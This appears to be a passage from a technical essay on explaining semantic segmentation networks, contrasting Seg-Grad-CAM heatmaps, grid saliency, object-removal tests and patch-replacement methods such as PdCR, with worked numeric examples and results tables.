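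Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, used the product without pooling and called the method Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. They trained U-Nets on Cityscapes, dental X-rays and kidney scans. For a Cityscapes image that Vinogradova and colleagues also used, they chose the class car and set M to the pixels predicted as car. Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the sky, trees and street, while the new method highlighted only pixels related to cars. In the dental and kidney examples, the new method's map centred on the relevant tooth or tumour, while the Seg-Grad-CAM map was hard to interpret.

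Both car maps used the same network, image, class and M, so the difference between them comes from the averaging. The car example is therefore a reason for caution about the sky map, because Seg-Grad-CAM can highlight trees for a class when a closely related formula, applied to the same network, does not.

Rheude and colleagues treat the tighter, car-only map as the more accurate one, but it could be wrong, because a network might use the street to recognise cars. Draelos and Carin reject this way of judging explanations. They argue that if a network identifies boats by the water around them, a correct map should highlight the water.

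Their own survey shows that a map's appearance can mislead. Online workers compared maps from the two methods for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's maps to be focused on the object, even though HiResCAM's were provably faithful for that network. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

### The tree's own pixels count towards the score

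The sky map has a second problem that restoring location does not solve. M contained every pixel of the image, so the score included the sky logit at each tree, road and car pixel. If sky fills a tenth of a street scene, nine tenths of the logits in the sum come from pixels that are not sky.

In the four-pixel strip, suppose A₂ also raises the sky logit at the tree pixels by 0.5 per unit, perhaps because some sky shows through the leaves. This adds 1.5 to the sky logit at each tree pixel. If the vegetation logit there is 6, the network still labels the pixel correctly. With M set to all four pixels, the gradients for A₂ become [1, 0, 0.5, 0.5], and multiplying at each position gives the map [1, 1, 1.5, 1.5].

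The tree is now the brightest part of the heatmap even without averaging, but its features raise the score only at the tree's own pixels. The labels of the two sky pixels do not depend on the tree, so this is not contextual dependence. For the heatmap to explain the sky's label, M must contain only the patch of sky in question.

Setting M to all pixels may also weaken the objection about averaging. Every position can affect at least its own pixels, so no part of the image is outside the receptive field of M. If the decoder were purely linear, all positions away from the image border would affect the summed logits equally, and averaging would lose almost nothing, as in CAM. A real decoder contains ReLUs, which pass signals at some positions and block them at others, so the gradients vary by an unknown amount. Rheude and colleagues published maps for cars, roads and traffic signs but not for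 sky, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed to the bright tree, though the problem with M exists regardless of the gradients.

### The choice of layer

The same network and image can give different heatmaps depending on the layer. Vinogradova and colleagues found that early layers produced edge-like patterns, while maps from after the bottleneck looked increasingly like the logits of the chosen class and the final segmentation. This suggests that a sky map from near the output would mostly highlight the sky. The highlighted tree therefore reflects one stage of the computation, and a map from another stage could suggest a different answer without contradicting it.

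They preferred the bottleneck because they found it more informative than the end of the decoder, where a heatmap nearly repeats the network's output. However, heatmaps from the bottleneck have lower resolution. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in classifiers. For an image of 224×224 pixels, deep feature maps may have only 7×7 or 14×14 cells, and enlarging them introduces artefacts. Shallower maps of 56×56 cells produce sharper heatmaps, but these are noisier and less specific to a class. Rheude and colleagues report that their method fails when small input images leave too few cells in the deepest layer.

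The layer is only one of several choices that affect the heatmap. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, studied a U-Net that finds the tips of cracks in metal from measurements of how the surface has moved. Their score was the mean logit over all pixels, which is equivalent to setting M to the whole image, up to a constant factor. For a single prediction, the heatmaps differed considerably between variants of CAM and also changed with the layers and the definition of the score. Talies and colleagues suspect that the U-Net's skip connections contribute to this by spreading the relevant features over several layers.

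Their study also contains evidence in favour of such maps. They added noise to the input pixels in order of their heatmap values and measured how quickly the prediction got worse. Gradient-based variants, including Grad-CAM, identified influential pixels better than variants without gradients. So a Grad-CAM map of a segmentation network can contain information about what the network uses, but this has to be checked for each network and task.

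In another experiment, they trained some U-Nets with an extra penalty that pushed the heat towards the corners of the image, away from the crack. The heat moved at least partly as intended, and the networks still found the crack tips as well as before. But their heatmaps became less faithful in the noise test. The experiment shows that good predictions do not guarantee a meaningful heatmap, though these networks, unlike ordinary ones, were trained to produce odd heatmaps.

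### What the bright tree could mean

Several explanations of the tree highlight remain open:

- The tree's features raise the sky logit at sky pixels. This would be contextual dependence, and it is plausible, since trees and sky often appear together. The map would still not show whether the tree matters more than the sky's own pixels, or whether it would be enough without them.
- The tree's features raise the sky logit only at the tree's own pixels, for instance where sky is visible between branches. They might raise the vegetation logit there even more. A feature that adds 1 to the sky logit and 3 to the vegetation logit produces heat for sky while making the label sky less likely, because Seg-Grad-CAM takes only the sky logit into account.
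- A feature that matters at sky positions is also strongly active on the tree, and the averaged weight carries the heat across, as in the four-pixel strip.
- The bright cells over the tree contain information about the sky next to it, since each cell at the bottleneck draws on a wide area of the image.
- The sky's own pixels do most of the work by a route that the map misses. Skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, and a smooth, empty sky may produce weak activations there. Weak activations get little heat even when the network relies on them, so the tree could be the brightest area simply because it has more texture.

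More than one of these may be true of the same network, but only the first implies that changing the tree would change the sky logits in a fixed patch of sky.

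## Grid saliency: finding the smallest context that preserves a label

The sky heatmap does not show whether the tree affects the label of a fixed patch of sky. One way to test this is to keep the patch, blank out the rest of the image, and find the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the sky score. Hoyer and colleagues proposed this method, which they called grid saliency, a year before the heatmap appeared.

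Grid saliency is adapted from a method for image classifiers. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) described two searches, which they called games. The deletion game looks for the smallest area whose removal makes the class score drop sharply. The preservation game looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. Grid saliency is a preservation game, changed so that only the score inside the target region R counts and R's own pixels always stay in the image. Because R is never removed, anything the search restores is context.

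### The objective

For a region R and a class c, the method has four steps:

1. Record the probability of c at every pixel of R in the original image.
2. Fill everything outside R with a constant colour.
3. Lay a coarse grid, the mask M, over the image. A cell with the value 1 restores the original pixels, a cell with the value 0 leaves them blank, and values in between mix the two.
4. Adjust the cells by gradient descent to make the following loss as small as possible.

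loss = λ × (sum of M) + (sum over pixels in R of max(p − q, 0)) / (number of pixels in R)

Here p is the probability of c at a pixel in the original image, and q is its probability at the same pixel in the edited one.

The second term measures how much of the original score is missing. Because of the max, a pixel whose probability rises above its original value contributes zero, so a gain at one pixel of R cannot offset a loss at another. The first term penalizes restored area, and the sparsity weight λ controls the strength of the penalty. Without this term, restoring the whole image would be optimal.

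An invented example shows how much the result depends on λ. Suppose every pixel in a pale patch of sky has a sky probability of 0.95 in the original image and 0.60 once the surroundings are blank. Restoring six cells of treetops raises it to 0.92, and also restoring 24 cells of rooftops brings it back to 0.95.

| Context restored | Cells | Sky probability | Loss, λ = 0.001 | Loss, λ = 0.01 | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
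|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Treetops | 6 | 0.92 | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Treetops and rooftops | 30 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

With the middle size penalty, the best mask covers the treetops. With the lowest penalty, it also covers the rooftops, for a gain of only 0.03, and with the highest penalty, it is empty.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to this kind of trade-off because area and score have no common unit, so masks made with different weights are hard to compare. For classifiers, they instead fix the area, say at 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, and find the mask of that size with the highest score. Repeating this for several sizes gives the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. In grid saliency the missing score is at least a probability, so λ can be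 read as the minimum probability that restoring a cell must recover to be worthwhile. The choice of λ is still arbitrary. Hoyer and colleagues set λ and the other parameters by checking the two loss terms and looking at the maps for a small set of images, which could favour settings whose maps look sensible. On their artificial data, though, results were similar over a broad range of settings.

### What an empty mask means

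The search can end with no context restored. Hoyer and colleagues saw this mostly with large, clearly identifiable cars and pedestrians, which kept their scores when everything around them was blank. They treat the empty mask as a valid result, meaning that the object is enough by itself.

This holds when the score inside R survives the blanking. The last column of the table above shows that a mask can also be empty when the patch has lost 0.35 of its probability, because the penalty on mask size outweighs the gain from recovering it. Reports of an empty mask should therefore include the score for R alone. A non-empty mask shows that context raises the score, which does not necessarily mean that the label depends on it. If the sky probability fell only from 0.95 to 0.85 without context, the label would still be sky, but a low enough λ would produce a mask full of treetops.

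Grid saliency cannot show context that lowers the score, because blanking out that context raises the probability in R and leaves nothing to recover. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* presents a more recent method that does identify such context, by sorting the surroundings of a region into positive, negative and irrelevant parts.

### Gradient maps for the same region

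For comparison, Hoyer and colleagues extended three gradient methods from classifiers to segmentation. All three compute the gradient of the region score, the mean probability of the class over R, with respect to the input pixels rather than an internal layer.

- The vanilla gradient is the size of this gradient at each pixel.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages over many noisy copies (25 here).
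- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over darker versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, also in 25 steps. The original method then multiplies the average by the pixel values, a step missing from the formula that Hoyer and colleagues give.

To get a context map, they set the values inside R to zero. They also averaged each map over blocks the size of the grid-saliency mask's cells, so that all four methods had the same resolution.

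### A test with a known bias

Nobody knows in advance which context a network uses in photographs, so Hoyer and colleagues built images whose context they controlled. Each is a 64×64 greyscale picture of a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One texture fills the digit and two others fill the upper and lower halves of the background, all from a pool of 25. The network has to outline and name the digit.

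In the unbiased version, every texture is equally likely with every digit. In the biased versions, one digit always comes with one background texture, placed at random in the upper or lower half. That texture never appears with any other digit under the strong bias, but it also appears with the others under the weak bias, which makes it a less reliable clue. Combining ten digits with five textures gave 50 datasets for each type of bias.

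They first checked that the networks, U-Nets trained on 50,000 images each, had learned the association. On unbiased test images, IoU fell clearly for the tied digit, and it fell more after training with the strong bias. Without this check, a saliency method could appear to miss a bias that the network had never learned.

Two measures then score the maps:

detection = (sum of M over the context) / (number of context pixels)

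localisation = (sum of M over the half with the tied texture) / (sum of M over the whole context)

If the context has 3,000 pixels and the map values there add up to 600, detection is 0.2. If 570 of the 600 lie in the half with the tied texture, localisation is 0.95. A map with evenly spread values gets about 0.5 for localisation, however large those values are. A useful method should give high detection for the tied digit and low detection for the others.

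| Method | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | High for the tied digit, low for the others | Above 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | High for the tied digit, but also for others | Near 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Unreliable, varies with the texture | Near 0.5 |
| Vanilla gradient | Unreliable, varies with the texture | Near 0.5 |

Integrated gradients responded to the bias about as strongly as grid saliency did. But its values were also high for digits with no bias, so a user would need a threshold to separate the two, which is hardest to find when the bias is weak. With the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, the biased digit could score higher or lower than the others depending on the texture, and some maps put more weight on the wrong half. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to gradients being sensitive to fine patterns. The methods ranked the same with three backbones.

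A reviewer of the paper by Hoyer and colleagues doubted whether perturbation and gradient methods are comparable. The two kinds of method do measure different things. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pixel can have a large gradient even when other parts of the image carry the same information, so gradients do not show which pixels are enough to preserve an output. The digit test is still fair to gradient methods in one respect, because it only requires them to identify which half of the background influenced the network, and any method for finding influential context should be able to do that.

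This test is easy, however, compared with picking out a tree among buildings, poles and parked cars. Grid saliency used a 4×4 mask here, and the border between the two textures runs exactly between the mask's second and third rows. A localisation score above 0.9 means that the method found the correct half of the image.

The test also showed that grid saliency misses evidence against a label. After training with a texture tied to the digit nine, the network became worse at labelling fours on unbiased images, probably because the texture behind a four now counted against that label. The saliency maps for four did not show this effect.

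### Which classes restored the labels in street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They used DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time, with the small MobileNetv2 backbone and a mask of 16×32 cells. For each target class, they computed the context mask of every sufficiently large object, looked up the true class of each restored pixel, and added up the mask values by class. This gave the share of the target's context saliency that fell on each context class, such as the share for riders that fell on bicycles.

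A class could have a large share of the saliency simply because it is common near the object. The paper therefore also computed each class's share of a ring of pixels around the objects. Compared with the ring, the saliency for riders shifted from road, vegetation and building to bicycle. For cars, it shifted from building and vegetation to road, sidewalk and other cars, and for bicycles it fell more on sidewalk than on road. The ring is a rough baseline because it contained 400,000 pixels per image, about a fifth of the frame, so for a few small objects it stretched well beyond their immediate surroundings.

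Another analysis examined correct and incorrect labels separately. The region R was the part of an object that received a particular label, and the mask showed which context supported that label.

| True class | Network's label | Images | Bicycle | Building | Vegetation | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 9% | 17% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
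| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 15% | 12% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| Pole | Pole | 410 | 2% | 23% | 28% | 4% |
| Pole | Building | 324 | 1% | 57% | 7% | 4% |
| Pole | Vegetation | 145 | 0% | 8% | 63% | 3% |

Bicycles account for 22% of the context saliency when the network labels riders correctly and 10% when it mislabels them as persons. For pedestrians, bicycles account for 3% when the label is correct and 18% when the network mislabels them as riders. In one image, the network labelled the arms, head and shoulders of a pedestrian with a pushchair as rider and the rest of the body as person. The mask for the rider label was strongest on the arms and the handles of the pushchair, which Hoyer and colleagues suggest may have resembled a bicycle's. Part of the "context" was the pedestrian's own body, because R covered only the mislabelled part.

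When the network labelled part of a pole as vegetation, 63% of the context saliency was on vegetation. The surrounding leaves may cause the network to mislabel thin poles. But these errors presumably happen mostly where a pole stands in front of a tree, where almost any mask near the pole would land on leaves. A comparison with a ring would help to separate these explanations, but the error analysis does not include one.

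The shares cover only images where the mask was non-empty and the search had brought the missing score down to 0.1 or less, which left 39 images for riders and 249 for cars in the first analysis. This excludes objects that needed no context and objects whose score the search could not restore. The 22% for bicycles therefore describes how the saliency was divided when context helped, not how often context helped or how much the bicycle raised the probability. Some rows of the error analysis also cover very few images, such as the eight for cars mislabelled as motorcycles.

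Sky is missing from all of these results. In their figure of class statistics, Hoyer and colleagues list seven target classes (car, bicycle, motorcycle, person, rider, pole and traffic sign) and eleven context classes (the same seven plus road, sidewalk, building and vegetation). Sky is also absent from their table of errors and their supplement's list of sample sizes. Some of the restored context may have been sky, since the listed classes account for only 79% of the saliency around correctly labelled poles. But these statistics don't show what supports a sky label. The same method could test this without changes, with R as a patch of sky and c as the class sky.

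### The cow labelled as a horse

The clearest single case is the cow mentioned earlier, which stood on a road in a COCO photograph and which the model labelled as a horse. Hoyer and colleagues computed the mask for the horse label to find the context responsible for the error. When they removed all the context, the model labelled the cow correctly.

Removing the surroundings changed the label from "horse" to "cow", not just the score. At least with this fill, the surroundings were therefore necessary context, in the sense used earlier, for the wrong label, and the cow's own pixels were enough for the right one.

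Hoyer and colleagues attribute the error to a bias in the training data, where they say horses are more likely than cows to be on roads. One image cannot establish this, but two tests could help. Counting how often each animal appears on a road in the training set would show whether the bias exists, and placing the same cow on grass, road and sand would show whether the road causes the error.

On another COCO photograph, the mask for a train included the rails when the network used the MobileNetv2 backbone, but with Xception, a more powerful backbone, the network labelled the train without them.

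### Coarse masks, fine masks and the fill

Each cell of the Cityscapes mask covers 64×64 pixels. Even if a few pixels of a bicycle wheel are enough to restore the label "rider", the mask has to restore the whole cell, including any road or pavement behind the wheel, and all of it counts in the class statistics. To limit this noise, Hoyer and colleagues excluded objects smaller than 10,000 pixels, about two and a half cells. For the analysis of errors they lowered the limit to 625 pixels, less than a sixth of a cell, so the shares for mislabelled regions are probably less precise than those for whole objects.

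A later method shows how much cell size matters. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, also search for a small region that preserves a label, but their search can remove parts of the object. They widen the object's outline a few pixels at a time until the network reproduces at least 90% of its original segmentation, measured by the Dice score, then prune this area by optimisation. On COCO images, a mask of 56×56 cells kept about twice as many pixels as the object contained. With 224×224 cells, it kept only about a fifth as many, and the segmentation was slightly better preserved (a Dice score of 0.81 instead of 0.77).

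A finer mask is not necessarily more accurate. Fong and Vedaldi found that detailed masks can exploit quirks of a network by adding patterns to the image. In one example, a mask meant to delete a pole left it in place and added sharp artefacts to the sky. They therefore recommend coarse, smooth masks, and Hoyer and colleagues kept theirs coarse for the same reason. The COCO masks of Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean often preserved little more than the object's boundary, so the mask itself drew the object's outline on an otherwise black image.

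Their experiments also suggest that small objects depend more on their surroundings. On COCO images and abdominal scans, the ratio of preserved pixels to object pixels fell as objects grew. Geometry explains part of this, because a 10-pixel margin adds 300% to the area of a square 20 pixels wide but only 44% to one 100 pixels wide. But the number of widening steps also fell as objects grew. Each step adds a margin of the same width, so small objects needed a wider margin of context in absolute terms.

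The fill colour also affects the result. A grey cow on a grey fill would be hard to segment even for a network that ignores context. For the digits, Hoyer and colleagues therefore tried five shades, from black to white, and for each image chose the one that best preserved the score with no context. This avoids a misleading loss of contrast, but it also selects the shade that makes context seem least necessary. In their work on image classifiers, Trędowicz and colleagues use a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the image as the fill, and they state that such a mask is sufficient only together with the fill. A network's response to any artificial fill may be unrepresentative, which is a general problem for interventions and is covered below.

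### More than one minimal mask

A search returns one mask, but several may work equally well. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 photographs, each divided into 49 patches, for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of a classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even though any two sets could share at most one patch. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) likewise argues that an image can have more than one explanation, since many separate parts of a peacock would each identify it.

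If treetops on the left and rooftops on the right could each restore a sky label, grid saliency would tend to keep whichever takes up fewer cells. If that were the treetops, the rooftops would be missing from the map even though they could also restore the label. A class with no saliency may therefore still influence the label.

Hoyer and colleagues also acknowledge in their supplement that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best mask. They found that the final mask usually contains more than the important pixels and could often be trimmed further with little loss. To reduce stray values, they reset every cell at or below 0.2 to zero after each step.

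Repeating the search is a partial check on whether a mask is unique. Trędowicz and colleagues ran their search five times on each image with different random seeds, and the masks for the same network overlapped with an average IoU of 0.52 to 0.62. Between a transformer and a convolutional network, the average IoU was only 0.12 to 0.13, although both sets of masks preserved the outputs about equally well. The masks therefore depend much more on the network than on the random seed. But repeated runs can keep finding the same solution when another exists, so agreement between them does not show that the mask is unique.

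### Context that works only alongside the object

Grid saliency never removes R, so it cannot show that context is sufficient without the object. The mask also doesn't show that the restored context is necessary in the full image, because the search only compares nearly blank images. In the invented example, the treetops add 0.32 to the sky probability when everything else around the patch is blank. With the rooftops and the rest of the scene in place, removing only the treetops might lower it from 0.95 to 0.94. So even if a run on the sky patch restored only trees, the trees might be neither sufficient nor necessary for the sky label. Testing necessity requires removing the trees and keeping everything else.

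## Removing objects and replacing patches to measure dependence

In a 2018 preprint, Shetty and colleagues ran removal tests on many pairs of classes. They removed one object at a time from photographs, filled in the hole, and checked whether a network still labelled the other classes as well as before.

### The removal test

The researchers used images from ADE20K. For each removal, they slightly widened the object's annotated outline and blanked the pixels inside. An inpainting network then filled the hole with plausible background. This network was trained without the segmentation network, so it had not learned to produce fills that mislead the segmentation network.

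Inpainting works badly for large holes, so they removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image. They also never removed "stuff" such as road, sky and field. That left 90 classes to remove, and they measured the effects on 140. The result for each pair of classes is a ratio:

AR(affected class, removed class) = (number of images in which the affected class's IoU changes by at least α) / (number of images that contain both classes)

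Here α is a fixed threshold. For example, AR(road, car) is 0.21, which means that erasing the car changed the IoU of road by α or more in 21% of the images containing both. It does not mean that the IoU fell by 21%, or that 21% of road pixels changed their label. The order of the classes also matters. AR(car, road) would describe how erasing the road affects the IoU of car, which this test could not measure.

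The comparison has to exclude the hole left by the removed object. Suppose an image has 10,000 road pixels, which the network labels correctly, and a car that covers another 2,000. If the inpainter fills the hole with road and the network labels it as road, but the annotation still has a car there, the IoU of road drops to 10,000/12,000, or 0.83, even though no label outside the hole has changed. Shetty and colleagues describe their measure as the change in the rest of the image, which avoids this problem.

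### Effects on roads, sidewalks and pots

Shetty and colleagues mainly tested UperNet, which had an mIoU of 0.377 on ADE20K. Removing cars affected the segmentation of road in 21% of images and sidewalk in 22%. They conclude that the network often uses cars to tell the two surfaces apart, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car on an empty street. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of images, often because the network relabelled the empty pot as a trash can. They consider this harmless because an empty pot does look like a trash can. In individual examples, removing trees disturbed the labelling of grass, and removing a street sign disturbed the labelling of road and sidewalk far from where the sign had been.

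In their supplement, Shetty and colleagues report that removing cars also affected sidewalk in four networks other than the original UperNet model, in 18% to 22% of images. The mIoU of these networks ranged from 0.324 to 0.420. A small network with a plain convolutional decoder instead of pyramid pooling was among those at 18%. Nakka and Salzmann's plain convolutional network hardly responded to small, distant changes, whereas erasing a car is a large edit, usually right next to the road.

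AR counts any large change in IoU, including improvements. If removing an object raises the IoU in 10% of images and lowers it in another 10%, AR is 20%, although the average change may be zero. The supplement therefore also shows the signed average change. Most changes were decreases, but removing lamps improved the labelling of ceiling lights, and removing armchairs improved the labelling of chairs and sofas, which the network could otherwise confuse with armchairs.

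AR also depends on how much of the image a class covers. If the network wrongly relabels 50 pixels of a 200-pixel sidewalk as road, the sidewalk's IoU falls from 1 to 0.75. With a 20,000-pixel sidewalk, the same error lowers the IoU only to 0.9975. Small areas therefore cross the threshold much more easily, so a high AR may partly reflect a class's small size rather than its reliance on context.

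### The entry for sky and trees

The supplement shows the matrix as a grid of colours, with only the rows and columns that have at least one value above 0.1. Sky is among the affected classes and tree among the removed ones, so removing at least one kind of object affected sky in more than 10% of the images that contained both. But the supplement gives no number for the cell where sky and tree meet, and its text mentions an effect of trees on sidewalk, not on sky.

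Even an exact value would be hard to interpret. When a tree in front of the sky is removed, the inpainter will often fill the hole with sky, so the edit removes a context class and adds more of the target class. The 30% limit also rules out removing the largest trees, which may affect the sky prediction most. Because Shetty and colleagues never removed sky, their test cannot show whether trees affect the prediction more than the sky's own pixels do. A more direct test would fix a patch of sky as R, replace the trees with buildings, and compare the sky score in R before and after.

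### Missing objects or visible repairs

Labels may change because an object is gone or because the filled hole looks odd. Shetty and colleagues argue that the matrix rules out the second explanation. It has a few high peaks and very low values elsewhere, whereas they would expect inpainting artefacts to affect the segmentation after every removal.

This argument works against artefacts that disturb the whole image regardless of which object was removed, but it is much weaker against local ones. A badly erased car leaves a smudge on the road, often beside a sidewalk, while a badly erased lamp leaves one on a wall or a table. Faulty fills would therefore affect particular neighbouring classes and could also produce a sparse matrix with peaks in plausible places. Some sparsity is inevitable anyway, because pairs such as bathtub and road rarely share an image and the threshold α hides small effects.

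Shetty and colleagues give better evidence in their supplement. They flipped the object's mask from left to right and inpainted that area instead, which left the object in place and produced a repair of the same size and shape elsewhere. The labels hardly changed, whereas they changed considerably when the car or the street sign itself was removed. However, the supplement shows this control for only two images, and a flipped mask may fall on a simpler background, such as open road instead of the edge between road and sidewalk. Repeating the control on the whole dataset would show how much of the 21% comes from the repair.

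The choice of inpainter can also affect the results. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed 1,306 objects from 307 scenes and measured how much vision-language models' descriptions changed. They were concerned that an inpainter fills the hole according to its own priors and may also alter pixels outside it. When they repeated the experiment with a second inpainter of a different type, their main findings held. Shetty and colleagues' inpainter changes only the hole, so a removed car's shadow may remain. They used just one inpainter, so another might give a different figure from 21%.

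### Training on images with objects removed

Shetty and colleagues also used removal to make networks less dependent on context. They added edited images to the training data, so that the network trained on roads without cars and pots without plants. They kept the original labels outside the removed object's area. Inside it, they either ignored the pixels or penalised the network for still predicting the removed class.

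The choice of objects to remove affected the mIoU. Picking them at random lowered it from 0.377 to 0.320, because this often removed large things such as beds and mountains, which the inpainter handles badly. Favouring small objects gave 0.379. The best version, at 0.385, mostly removed classes that the network already labelled well and penalised predictions of the removed class inside the hole. A control that ignored the labels of small objects but left the objects in the picture reached only 0.354.

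With the best version, removing cars affected the segmentation of road in 9% of images and sidewalk in 14%. For pillows, the largest effect of removing any other class fell from 53% to 32%. But the same inpainter produced both the training and the test images, so the network may partly have learned to handle the inpainter's fills rather than missing cars.

Results on unedited photographs avoid this problem. The table shows IoU for 258 images with cars and 149 without.

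| Network | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UperNet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| UperNet with removal training | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Removal training helped on images without cars and made little difference on images with cars. A general improvement should have appeared in both groups, so this suggests the network became less dependent on cars.

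The drop from 0.67 to 0.40 does not measure how much cars help UperNet find sidewalks. Photographs without cars may show country lanes, parks or pedestrian squares, where sidewalks are narrower, have no kerb or look more like the road. These scenes could be harder even for a network that ignores cars. Comparing the two networks on the same 149 images is fairer. Removal training gained 0.06 on those images, a small part of the 0.27 gap. The rest could come from harder scenes, remaining dependence on cars, or both.

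In another experiment, Shetty and colleagues trained networks on three classes, car, road and sidewalk, using only images with at least two of them. UperNet scored 0.52 on images with a single class, compared with 0.67 when its training had included such images. In this small setting, removal training helped mainly when the training set lacked single-class images, raising the score on them from 0.52 to about 0.65. When the training set already included them, removal training barely changed the single-class score and lowered the score on the full test set from 0.774 to 0.742.

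### Edited images and promptable models

Researchers now use generative image editors for similar tests of models that segment whatever a text prompt names. In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) replaced objects with similar ones, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and then prompted for the original object. The correct response is an empty mask, but the models often outlined something. Li and colleagues attribute this to reliance on context, but the replacement's resemblance to the original object could also explain the error.

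In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the object and changed its surroundings. For example, they placed a teddy bear in snow and prompted for "polar bear". SAM 3 wrongly accepted 7.9% of such prompts, YOLO-World 70.5% and Grounded SAM 2 98.1%. Grounded SAM 2 accepted over 90% of every kind of misleading prompt in the benchmark, so its result is weak evidence of dependence on context. YOLO-World's errors look more specific to context, because it accepted only 18.7% of prompts when a misleading surface pattern suggested the wrong object.

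### Replacing one patch at a time

Object removal needs an annotated object, and Shetty and colleagues could not use it for sky. Replacing small squares of the image avoids both limits. In *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (February 2026), Jiang and colleagues introduced perturbation-driven causal reasoning, or PdCR. It replaces one patch of an image with a patch from another image and measures how well the network then segments a target region R. The measure is the Dice score:

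Dice = 2 × overlap / (number of predicted pixels + number of true pixels)

In the earlier example for IoU, the network labelled 110 pixels as sky, including 90 of the 100 true ones. The Dice score is 180/210, or 0.86, compared with an IoU of 0.75. PdCR computes the average change in this score over N replacements of the same patch:

effect of a patch = (sum over N replacements of (Dice in R after − Dice in R before)) / N

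Suppose the Dice score in R is 0.80, and three replacements change it to 0.70, 0.76 and 0.73. The average change is −0.07. The segmentation got worse without the original patch, so the patch was helpful and appears in red on the PdCR map. If the average change is positive, the patch was harmful and appears in blue.

Jiang and colleagues used patches of 8×8 pixels and a square R of 32×32. In an image of 256×256 pixels, that leaves 1,008 patches outside R, and replacing each one 50 times would take 50,400 runs of the network. They save time by pruning:

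1. Replace each patch three times. If every replacement changes the Dice score by less than 0.02, treat the patch as irrelevant and set its effect to zero.
2. Replace each remaining patch 50 times and average the changes. They chose 50 because the averages for most networks had settled by then.

If 30% of the patches pass the first step, the total falls to about 18,000 runs, but the first step also removes some influential patches. If one replacement in five would change the score enough, the chance that none of three does is 0.8³, or about 51%.

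A patch may also seem irrelevant because other patches contain the same information. If treetops line the whole lower edge of an area of sky, replacing one 8×8 patch leaves most of them visible. Replacing any single patch could then have no effect, even if the trees as a whole were necessary for the label. Object removal handles this case better because it erases the whole tree at once.

### Whether pasted patches stay realistic

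Jiang and colleagues require a replacement patch to disrupt the context, keep the image within the distribution of real test images, and have an effect traceable to the patch. They argue that common fills fail these conditions in medical images. Many skin photographs already have dark corners, so blacking out a corner changes nothing, and blurring smooth skin changes very little. They therefore cut replacement patches at random from set-aside real images.

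Each pasted patch shows real tissue, but the combined image is not a real photograph. The patch may have a different skin tone, cut off a blood vessel at its edge, or place a piece of a dark corner in the middle of the skin. In an 8×8 patch, 28 of the 64 pixels lie on the border, so any visible seam is a large part of the edit. Averaging over 50 replacements evens out differences in their content, but it does not cancel the effect of seams if most replacements have one. A patch from another lesion also adds evidence of a lesion, so the edit does more than remove the original context.

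Although the patches are within the distribution of real images, the images that contain them may not be. Replacements that matched the surrounding colour and brightness would show how much of the measured effect comes from the seams around the patches.

### Comparison with Seg-Grad-CAM and MiSuRe

Jiang and colleagues tested PdCR on two datasets. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, which are mostly large and compact. FIVES contains images of the retina, in which the network has to find thin, branching blood vessels. They trained twelve networks on each dataset and made maps for 50 skin images and 28 retinal images.

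They compared PdCR with Seg-Grad-CAM and with MiSuRe, the method described earlier that widens an object's outline and then prunes the area inside. For each map, they scored how strongly the ten most salient regions influenced R. The table gives the average scores over the twelve networks, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Seg-Grad-CAM | MiSuRe | PdCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
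| FIVES | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

PdCR had the highest score for every network on both datasets. But this test favours PdCR, because PdCR ranks patches by the effect of changing them, and maps score higher on the test when they find regions whose change has a large effect.

MiSuRe looks for a sufficient region instead. In the pruning step, Hasany and colleagues minimise a loss:

loss = λ × (mean value of the mask) + γ × (roughness of the mask) + (1 − weighted Dice score)

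The first term favours a small mask, and the second favours a smooth one. The third compares the new segmentation with the original, weighting the object twice as heavily as the background. Distant context can enter the mask only if the widening reaches it. A region can be sufficient without being necessary, so a low score in the PdCR comparison does not mean that MiSuRe fails to find a sufficient region.

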